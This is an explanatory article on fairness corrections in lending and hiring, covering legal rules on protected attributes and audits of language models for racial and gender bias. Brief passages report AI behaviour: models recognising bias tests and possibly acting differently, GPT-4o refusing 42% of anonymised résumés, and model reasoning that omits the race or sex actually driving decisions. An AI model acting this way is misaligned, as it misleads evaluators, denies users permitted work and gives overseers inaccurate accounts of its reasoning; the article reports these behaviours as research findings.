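If an insurer averages the group prices using the same weights for every customer, its total premiums may not match its expected claims, so Lindholm and colleagues allow other weights. Each averaged price still lies between the prices for the separate groups. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a different premium that is less sensitive to the protected attribute. In its simulation, the riskiest customers pay more than the model's price for men, the riskier group.

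### Corrections without the group at prediction time

Averaging needs the attribute only during training. *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) also trains with the attribute, but then replaces each person's real value with one predicted from their other features. On seven datasets, it reports less bias than reweighting and predictions at least as accurate.

This approach can backfire at the biased bank. If the program uses the likelier group for each credit history, it treats everyone with a long history as group 0 and everyone else as group 1. The scores become 75% for people with a long history and 5% for everyone else. A long history now raises the score by 70 points because using the likelier group transfers nearly all the officers' bias to credit history. The gap in average scores between the groups is 28 points, which is wider than after simple deletion.

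Guessing the group and then applying a group-specific correction is unreliable as well. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find that this generally fails to achieve parity. Their own method for two groups uses two numbers for each person: the original prediction and a measure of how strongly the person's features point to one group,

Δ(x) = P(A=1 | x)/P(A=1) − P(A=0 | x)/P(A=0).

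Someone with Δ = 0 has features that are equally common in both groups and keeps their original score. For everyone else, the method matches people whose features suggest opposite groups and moves their scores closer together. On data about law students and crime, its results were close to those of a correction that used everyone's actual group. It cannot help a bank that has only credit history, because the score and Δ then both depend on credit history alone.

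Franks and Miroshnikov (2025), who work at the US lender Discover, point out that lenders must tell applicants which factors led to a refusal and often don't know the final cut-off while they build a model. Their method, described in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*, subtracts a weighted sum of simple functions of the features from the original score. They choose the weights to balance predictive performance against the demographic-parity gap averaged over all cut-offs. Because the correction is a sum, the lender can explain the new score by combining explanations of its parts.

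The average gap across cut-offs can be much smaller than the gap at the cut-off the lender eventually chooses. In the loan example, the lending gap is 40 points for every cut-off between 25% and 75% and zero elsewhere, so the average is 20 points.

### Who bears the cost

The methods differ in whom they make worse off. For the loan example, the table lists the people who lose a loan that the uncorrected rule would have given them.

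| Method | Group needed for each decision | Lending gap afterwards | Who loses a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs for demographic parity (60%) | Yes | 0 | 200 people in group 0 |
| Cut-offs for equal opportunity | Yes | 18 points | 222 people in group 0 |
| Reject option, θ = 0.75 | Yes | −100 points | 800 people in group 0 |
| Standardised scores | Yes | 40 points | Nobody |
| Averaging out the attribute | No | 40 points | Nobody |

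How a partial correction affects different people depends on how the remaining gap is measured, and Generali Lince and colleagues compare two measures. If the penalty grows with the squared distance between the groups' scores, the best correction moves everyone part of the way to parity, as Tierny and colleagues' mixture does. If the penalty counts only how many people's scores remain unmatched, the best correction fully corrects the scores that can be matched with little change and leaves the others as they were. They connect the first measure with the view that society should share the burden of reducing inequality, and the second with the view that as many people as possible should reach an acceptable level. In their experiments, moving everyone part of the way usually gave better trade-offs, even when the gap was measured by the number of unmatched scores.

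Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the company, which can then invest in better ones. The loan example is less reassuring, because the most accurate rule that equalizes the true positive rates denies loans to 222 people in group 0 who would otherwise have received them, 167 of whom would have repaid, and doesn't give group 1 any more loans. Lowering group 0's rate by one point reduces the bank's correct decisions by 4.3, while raising group 1's rate by one point reduces them by 9, since the bank must lend to 18 more people with short histories to reach 4.5 who repay. Raising group 1's rate to group 0's level would require lending to 462 more people, 346 of whom would default.

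Equal opportunity and demographic parity still create different incentives. If the bank found new features that predicted repayment perfectly, it could lend to everyone who would repay and satisfy equal opportunity without losing profit. Demographic parity would still require it to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would default, because 65% of one group and 45% of the other repay.

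## May a correction use the protected attribute, and what if it was never recorded?

In the loan example, a bank that knows each applicant's group can lend to both groups at the same rate and still get 65% of its decisions right. If it knows only credit history, it can get at most 55% right. But the law may forbid a lender from considering an applicant's group, or even asking about it.

A lender can use the attribute at three points, which the law treats differently. In *testing*, it compares a finished model's decisions across groups. In *training*, it uses the attribute to shape a model that won't take it as an input, as with Zafar's constraints. At the *moment of decision*, it looks at the applicant's group, which group-specific cut-offs and feature repair require.

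### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law

*Disparate treatment* means treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* arises when a neutral policy burdens one group disproportionately without a legitimate reason. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in employment in 1971 (*Griggs v. Duke Power*) and in housing in 2015.

The bank's rule treats people with equal histories equally, so the only possible claim against it is disparate impact. If the bank closes the gap with a separate cut-off for each group, it refuses some members of group 0 because of their group, which is disparate treatment. A lender that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can therefore become liable for disparate treatment.

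US federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 set out to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it directs the agencies that write the detailed rules, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB administers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics.

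From 1977, the regulation under the Act recognised disparate impact. A lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet equally well. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted this test in April 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as 21 July.

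Lenders still cannot legally use a neutral feature as a proxy if they designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. The bank uses credit history because it predicts repayment, so the 40-point lending gap is lawful on the CFPB's reading of the Act, however well credit history reveals the group. Sharma's test for single-feature proxies can show that a feature reveals the group, but not why a lender chose it.

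The CFPB argues that the Act prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, unlike the employment and housing statutes under which the Supreme Court allowed claims based on effects. It also worries that lenders who fear these claims will balance their decisions by race. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and most opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report that invited courts to "look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

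That last argument is especially strong for indirect links, which can produce a gap that nobody at the bank intends. Whether the law should address such a gap depends on whether credit history is an acceptable reason for it.

The change applies only to ECOA. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, and some state laws allow them for other loans. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

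### What a US lender may do with the attribute

The law on using protected attributes at the moment of decision is fairly clear. A credit scoring system may use age, as long as it doesn't count against elderly applicants, but may not use any other characteristic that ECOA protects. This rules out group-specific cut-offs by race or sex, and any score that takes either as an input.

Under an earlier exception, a for-profit lender could set up a *special purpose credit programme* for people its usual standards would probably exclude, and restrict it to members of a particular group. The 2026 rule bars these programmes from selecting people by race, colour, national origin or sex.

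Testing is easier to defend. Lenders may collect some information they otherwise couldn't if it is for a *self-test*, a check of their own compliance, and they don't use it to judge applications. A few commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants for such checks. The CFPB declined because it considered this guidance too detailed for a regulation.

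Using the group only in training falls between the two. Suppose the bank uses recorded groups to train a group-blind model, and the model learns to favour customers of phone network Q because most of them belong to group 1. The finished model never receives the group, but the bank designed it to raise lending to group 1. The ban covers proxies intended to *advantage* a group as well as those intended to harm one, so a court could well decide that it applies. Lipton and colleagues' objection that such models treat people differently by group under another name would then matter legally as well as practically.

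Averaging out the attribute is probably safer, because it is meant to stop features from acting as proxies for the group. It also does not change the 40-point gap in the loan example.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from *indirect discrimination*, where a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim, but it can almost never justify direct discrimination this way. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more errors for some groups might argue that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe.

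Intention matters much less in EU law than in the United States. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire someone because of pregnancy was direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is "inextricably linked" to sex.

Weerts and colleagues argue that the same reasoning can apply to a model that meets two conditions. It must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the characteristic, and it must apply that criterion in a way that treats someone less favourably. A model could meet both without its developer knowing, especially if the link appears only when the model combines several features.

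Credit history would almost certainly fail the first condition, because 40% of group 1 have long histories and 20% of group 0 have short ones. The bank's rule would count as indirect discrimination at most, and the bank could try to justify it. A model that marks people down for being a "wife" in the Adult dataset is a much stronger candidate for direct discrimination, since nearly all the wives are women. The answer is uncertain for cases between these two. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court has approached such criteria intuitively and not always consistently. They offer their framework as a source of warning signs, and a model that shows none of them may still discriminate directly.

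Direct discrimination is broad enough to cover some corrections too. A bank that sets a separate cut-off for each group treats some members of group 0 less favourably on grounds of their group, whatever its motive. A European bank would need one of the narrow exceptions to defend this.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Another obstacle is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of *special categories* of personal data. These include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. A bank may therefore lack the data it needs to check whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority.

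The EU AI Act of 2024 made an exception for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and a 2026 amendment has widened it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that it came into force on 27 July.

The new Article 4a, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, allows these providers to process special categories "to the extent strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, with safeguards for people's rights. According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission had proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final article extends beyond providers of high-risk systems.

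The article covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so it supports using the attribute in training as well as in testing. It doesn't change discrimination law, so it gives a bank no new right to decide applications by group. The bank may also lack the data that the article allows it to process. The same amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so some providers have less immediate reason to look for bias.

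### Inferring race from a surname and an address

US lenders have to record race and sex for mortgage applications, but they are not allowed to ask about them for most other consumer loans. An auditor who wants to compare racial groups in car loans or credit cards therefore usually has to estimate each applicant's race. From January 2028, lenders must also comply with the CFPB's revised rule on small-business lending data.

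The standard method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide among racial groups, then updates them with the applicant's address. For two groups, the calculation is

odds of group 1 = [P(group 1 | surname)/P(group 0 | surname)] × [P(area | group 1)/P(area | group 0)].

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group 1 and 1 in every 10,000 members of group 0. This multiplies the odds by 3, giving 4.5, or a probability of 82%.

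The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are unrelated within each group. That condition fails if, for instance, members of group 1 with a particular surname tend to live in areas where few others from group 1 live. The method also works less well where neighbourhoods are mixed or the groups share surnames, and it can misclassify people who have taken a spouse's name.

### How wrong guesses distort an audit

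Errors in the guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Assume the two groups are equal in size and the auditor misclassifies a share ε of each. Let m₀ be the lending rate among members of group 0 whom the auditor misclassifies as group 1, and m₁ the rate among members of group 1 whom the auditor misclassifies as group 0.

Now put the misclassified people back where they belong. Group 0 exchanges a share ε of people with lending rate m₁ for the same share with rate m₀, so its overall rate rises by ε(m₀ − m₁). Group 1's rate falls by the same amount. Therefore

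true gap = measured gap + 2ε(m₀ − m₁).

An auditor could guess each person's group from the phone networks in the earlier example. Network Q serves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, so assigning its customers to group 1 and everyone else to group 0 misclassifies 10% of each group. Network is unrelated to credit history within each group, so the misclassified people get loans at their own group's usual rate, 80% for group 0 and 40% for group 1. The bank therefore lends to 76% of the people assigned to group 0 and 44% of those assigned to group 1. The auditor measures a gap of 32 percentage points, when the true gap is 40.

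Inferring the protected attribute from an address can distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose people's credit histories resemble their neighbours', so that misclassified members of group 1 get loans 80% of the time and misclassified members of group 0 get them 40% of the time. If the overall rates are unchanged, the measured gap is 48 points. Wang and colleagues warn of errors in both directions when the inferred attribute matches the true one poorly.

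### Fairness towards a guess is not fairness towards the group

Using a guess to correct decisions is riskier than using it to measure them. If the bank equalises lending between the inferred groups, the measured gap is zero, and the formula reduces to

true gap = 2ε(m₀ − m₁).

The correction does not force m₀ and m₁ to be equal. With 10% errors, the true gap could be as large as 20 points, and it is guaranteed to disappear only if the guesses are always right.

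Suppose the bank wants to lend to 60% of the customers of each phone network. Among Q customers, 44% have long histories, so the bank lends to all of them and to a random 29% of those with short histories. On the other network, where 76% have long histories, it lends to a random 79% of those people and nobody else. The results are as follows:

| | Inferred group 0 | Inferred group 1 | True group 0 | True group 1 |
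|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans | 600 | 600 | 654 | 546 |

The bank has exact parity between the inferred groups, but a gap of almost 11 points remains between the real ones. The misclassified members of group 0 benefit from a correction meant for group 1, and 86% of them get loans, compared with only 32% of the misclassified members of group 1.

An auditor who knows the error rate can sometimes recover the true gap. Under the bank's original rule, dividing the measured 32 points by 1 − 2ε = 0.8 gives the correct 40. This works because lending doesn't depend on phone network within each group. The correction makes lending depend on the network, so a bank that uses the same guesses to correct its decisions and to audit them will find no gap, even after dividing by 0.8.

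Generali Lince and colleagues, who found that such corrections generally fail, plot an example with predictions on a continuous scale. Correcting by the guessed group leaves the gap between the true groups in place, while their own method brings the two groups' distributions together.

They also describe a better use for a guess, as one more feature. If the training data contain the true groups, the method can learn how reliable the guess is and allow for its errors. The bank's position then ranges from that of a group-blind lender, if the guess is worthless, to that of a group-aware lender, if it is perfect. The earlier rule for the phone networks, which reached exact parity between the true groups, works this way. The bank could work out how many Q customers with short histories should get loans only because it knew how the true groups were divided between the networks.

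### Training when few people have disclosed their group

Developers often know the protected attribute for only some people. Wang and colleagues cite the finding that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Several methods in their survey train a classifier on the people who disclosed their group and use it to predict the groups of the others. Some of these also account for the classifier's confidence in each prediction. Another method uses *active learning*, in which the program selects the people whose groups would be most useful to know.

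These methods work best if people who disclose their group resemble those who don't, which is doubtful when people fear discrimination. Wang and colleagues note that applicants for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex may not disclose their sex. The people who most need a correction may then be missing from the data.

### Training with related features instead

If nobody has recorded the protected attribute, a developer can choose features believed to be related to it. *FairRF*, one of the methods in the survey, penalises a model when its predictions are correlated with these features. The hope is that predictions unrelated to these features will also be unrelated to the protected attribute.

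In the loan example, the outcome depends on which feature the developer names. If the developer names phone network, a strict penalty equalises lending between the networks. The most accurate rule under that penalty gets 67% of decisions right but leaves a gap of 10 to 11 points between the true groups. If the developer names credit history, the bank must ignore it, which removes the gap but makes only 55% of decisions correct.

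The method therefore assumes that the chosen features are closely related to the group and that the model doesn't need them to predict the label. A mediator violates the second assumption. The first is also easy to get wrong, as Chang and colleagues found for sex in the Adult dataset.

A related feature can occasionally be a better category than the attribute itself. The *Gender Shades* study of face analysis compared people by skin type rather than race because racial labels vary between places and periods, and people with the same label can look very different. Skin type was also closer to what the software might be responding to. This reasoning doesn't apply to credit history, where the concern is the difference between the groups themselves.

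### Training without naming any group

Other methods try to protect the people a model serves worst. Wang and colleagues call this *Rawlsian fairness*, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. In their version, the developer divides people into subgroups without using the protected attribute, then minimises the variance in average benefit across subgroups.

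The result depends on what counts as a benefit. If it is a correct decision, the bank's original rule already benefits both groups equally, because it is right about 75% of people with long histories and 75% of those with short ones. The lending gap therefore stays at 40 points. If the benefit is a loan, the bank must lend at the same rate to people with long and short histories, and accuracy falls to 55%. Wang and colleagues add that the least advantaged "group" may consist mainly of people the model happened to misclassify, in which case the method optimizes for outliers.

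*Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar predictions, and it also needs no record of anyone's group. The developer defines a distance between people, and the closer two people are, the less their predictions may differ. If the developer places people with long and short credit histories far apart, the bank's rule passes, but if they are placed close together, the bank can barely use credit history. To choose the distance, the developer must therefore still decide whether credit history is a legitimate reason for lending.

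None of these methods lets the developer check the result for the protected groups. That check requires the true attribute, but only for a sample of people. If the bank could record it for 500 randomly chosen applicants from each group, it could estimate the 11-point gap left by the phone-network correction to within about 6 points, which is enough to detect the gap.

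## What happens when a language model reads the features as text?

A bank that trains its own model chooses which columns the model receives. An employer who asks a large language model to assess a résumé gives it a page of text. The applicant's name, address, college, hobbies and dialect may all carry information about their group, and the employer can't remove that information by deleting a column.

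Employers usually have no training data to reweight either, because the link between these clues and the model's score comes from the developer's training. Most employers can use the finished model only through an online service, but they can still change the instructions, remove parts of the résumé or correct the scores afterwards. To edit how the model represents race or sex internally, they need an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its parameters.

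### What a résumé reveals without a name

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models could identify ethnicity and sex almost perfectly from these details.

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. Identifying sex took a combination of weaker clues, as in redundant encoding. Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying sex (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 when it saw only languages. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

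Deleting the languages line from a résumé doesn't stop a model from inferring the applicant's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every résumé the same languages line, "English", and varied only the description of community work and interests. Open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but with the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%.

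To test whether models that can detect someone's background also use it, Tan and colleagues asked 18 models to score every version of each résumé and counted how often each group got the top score. Chinese and Caucasian versions generally did better than Malay and Indian ones, and men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 percentage points. This measure magnifies small differences, because a résumé can miss the top score by a single point.

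Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores, with any common difference between minority and Anglo versions below 0.13 points out of 100. They held languages constant, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Tan and colleagues changed only the stated language, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested, although no job required a particular language.

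The format of an audit can also create a gap in selection rates. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and one comparison with Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule. When allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

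Experiments that change only a name or a hobby keep qualifications the same, so they cannot measure a gap that arises through differences in qualifications. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built résumés that preserve the relationships between sex, race, education and experience in the US population.

They generated 60,884 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They drew each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a census survey and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. First names depended on sex and age, and surnames on race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, which prevented stray differences in wording between groups.

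Four language models scored the résumés as text, from 0 to 100. Four vision-language models, which also accept images, scored pictures of the résumés with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. With five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models for each format, there were 120 cases. Yu and colleagues used path-specific effects to split each one:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through name and address.

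Qualifications here mean education and years of experience. The table gives some of the results for sex, in points. Positive numbers favour men.

| Occupation, model and format | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B, text | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini, text | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 1.08 | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 |
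| Construction labourers, InternVL2 8B, no photo | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Construction labourers, InternVL2 8B, photo | 7.16 | 7.36 | 0.19 | −0.39 |

The total effect can be misleading. Among software developers, for example, an auditor who compared men's and women's scores would find no difference, because men's advantage in qualifications offset two effects in women's favour. Direct and indirect effects cancelled in this way in 6 of the 120 cases. Both indirect paths had a significant effect in 53 cases, while only qualifications did in 6 others and only name and address did in another 6.

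Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. In the most striking case, shown in the table, photos gave male construction labourers a 7-point advantage.

A direct effect appeared in 49 of the 80 cases without a photo, even though the résumé never stated the attribute. Chance alone would produce about four. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. But if a model infers sex from a name, that influence should count as part of the name path, not as a direct effect.

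This is probably because the analysis groups names and places coarsely. It sorts first names by the age group they suggest and whether they are typical of men, women or neither, states into four regions, and education into three levels. Anything a particular name, state or degree adds beyond its category can look like a direct effect, just as an unrecorded mediator can. The 49 cases are good evidence that models respond to group information in the text, but weaker evidence about which path that information takes. The accountants' results, with large effects in opposite directions, need particular caution because few women have names typical of men, and the data therefore contain little information about how a model would score such women.

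Yu and colleagues treat qualifications as legitimate and name and address as proxies, but acknowledge that other choices are possible. An employer might consider an address relevant to a job with early shifts. A critic might object to rewarding years of experience if women have fewer because they cared for children. The researchers have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias planted in a model. The study used only older models, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

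### Audits of newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical applications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than human employers had in a large field experiment. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

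An audit of still newer models also found little demographic bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and only the names signalled race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. In the rankings, being listed first of four helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference.

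Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four copies of one application under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as tests without prompting.

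Dialect is another clue to a speaker's race, and the results differ from those for names. In the best-known early study, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). As *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts, the models associated AAVE with more negative adjectives, even though they expressed more favourable stereotypes when the text stated the speaker's race. They also suggested less prestigious jobs when the text was in AAVE.

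Newer models still have this problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant for 14 of the models.

Training may be one source of the link. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language from training data, and that *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during later training, often score it lower than other text. An audit that changes only names would miss bias from either source.

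### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore race and sex, and early experiments suggested that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated the test with four different instructions and again found almost no gap when the prompt was simple.

They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Even with the same instructions against bias, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Removing all references to diversity from the company description made little difference.

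Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a short explanation helped some models and harmed others, and that gaps were slightly larger on average.

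These results limit what we can conclude from the reassuring audits, because Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran both used short, standard prompts. Longer prompts with realistic company details might produce gaps in the newer models too.

Telling models to ignore gender also did little in a Japanese experiment. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés under 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the difference was still 0.14, and the change was not statistically significant. They tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

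### Removing names and other clues

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used software to replace each name with a placeholder. This removed nearly the whole gap in the four models they could analyse. The design guaranteed that result, because the male and female versions differed only in the name and were identical after redaction. The experiment shows that the name caused the gap, but not how well redaction would work on real résumés, which differ in other ways. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés with placeholders.

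In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gap could remain by giving five mostly older models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions and asking for salary estimates. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. The estimates were 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions.

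In a further test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, so redacting them would leave a substantial part of it in place. These shares depend on the descriptions the researchers chose, and many real résumés will contain less stereotyped wording.

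More thorough redaction soon removes useful information. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes software that suggests the order in which hiring committees should read applications for academic jobs. The software removes names, contact details, addresses and birth dates before scoring, but keeps the names of institutions because they help identify relevant candidates. Like credit history in the loan example, an institution's name can reveal both a person's group and something the decision-maker wants to know.

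Karvonen and Marks tested this kind of clue by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges, despite instructions not to discriminate. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so race may not explain the whole effect.

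Removing free text altogether would hide more clues, but the employer would have to remove it from every résumé. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two otherwise identical résumés, the models tended to prefer the one with a section on activities and interests, whatever background the section suggested.

### Editing the model's internal representation

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every layer. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these activations. If race has such a direction, an engineer can remove differences along it without changing the résumé.

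Karvonen and Marks found the direction by comparing a model's average activations for synthetic applications from Black and White people. They scaled the difference so that highly variable numbers would not dominate it, then set its length to 1. Call the result u. Next, they measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b. While the model reads a résumé, the program replaces every activation v with

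v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along u. If the group averages are at 1 and 3, then b = 2, and the program moves every activation to 2, whether it started at 1.2 or 2.8. The program makes the same correction for sex, and repeats both at every layer and for every piece of text. It treats all applicants identically, so the employer doesn't need to know anyone's group.

In four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually to below 1, even with the realistic company details. It also worked for the college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions using different text. An earlier attempt by other researchers roughly halved bias in two smaller models but did not transfer well between prompts.

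The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points. A simpler edit that set the position along u to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

Removing one direction doesn't remove all information about the group, just as subtracting group averages from credit history left everyone's group recoverable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a related task on Llama 2 7B, an older model, using edits meant to switch the gender in the model's activations. New classifiers identified the original gender 78% of the time before any edit and 89% to 99% of the time after standard edits, so edits that successfully changed the output also made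 the original gender easier to detect. A more flexible method reduced the classifiers' accuracy on gender to 63%, but their accuracy on the person's profession also fell by 6.7 points from 56%.

Similar edits may be possible for dialect, which an employer cannot simply black out. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds a dialect direction using 7,000 pairs of sentences in African American and Standard American English. It tests several edit strengths to balance reducing bias against preserving the model's ability to handle language.

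Karvonen and Marks compared applicants with the same qualifications, so their results don't show how the edit would affect a gap that arises from differences in qualifications, such as years of experience.
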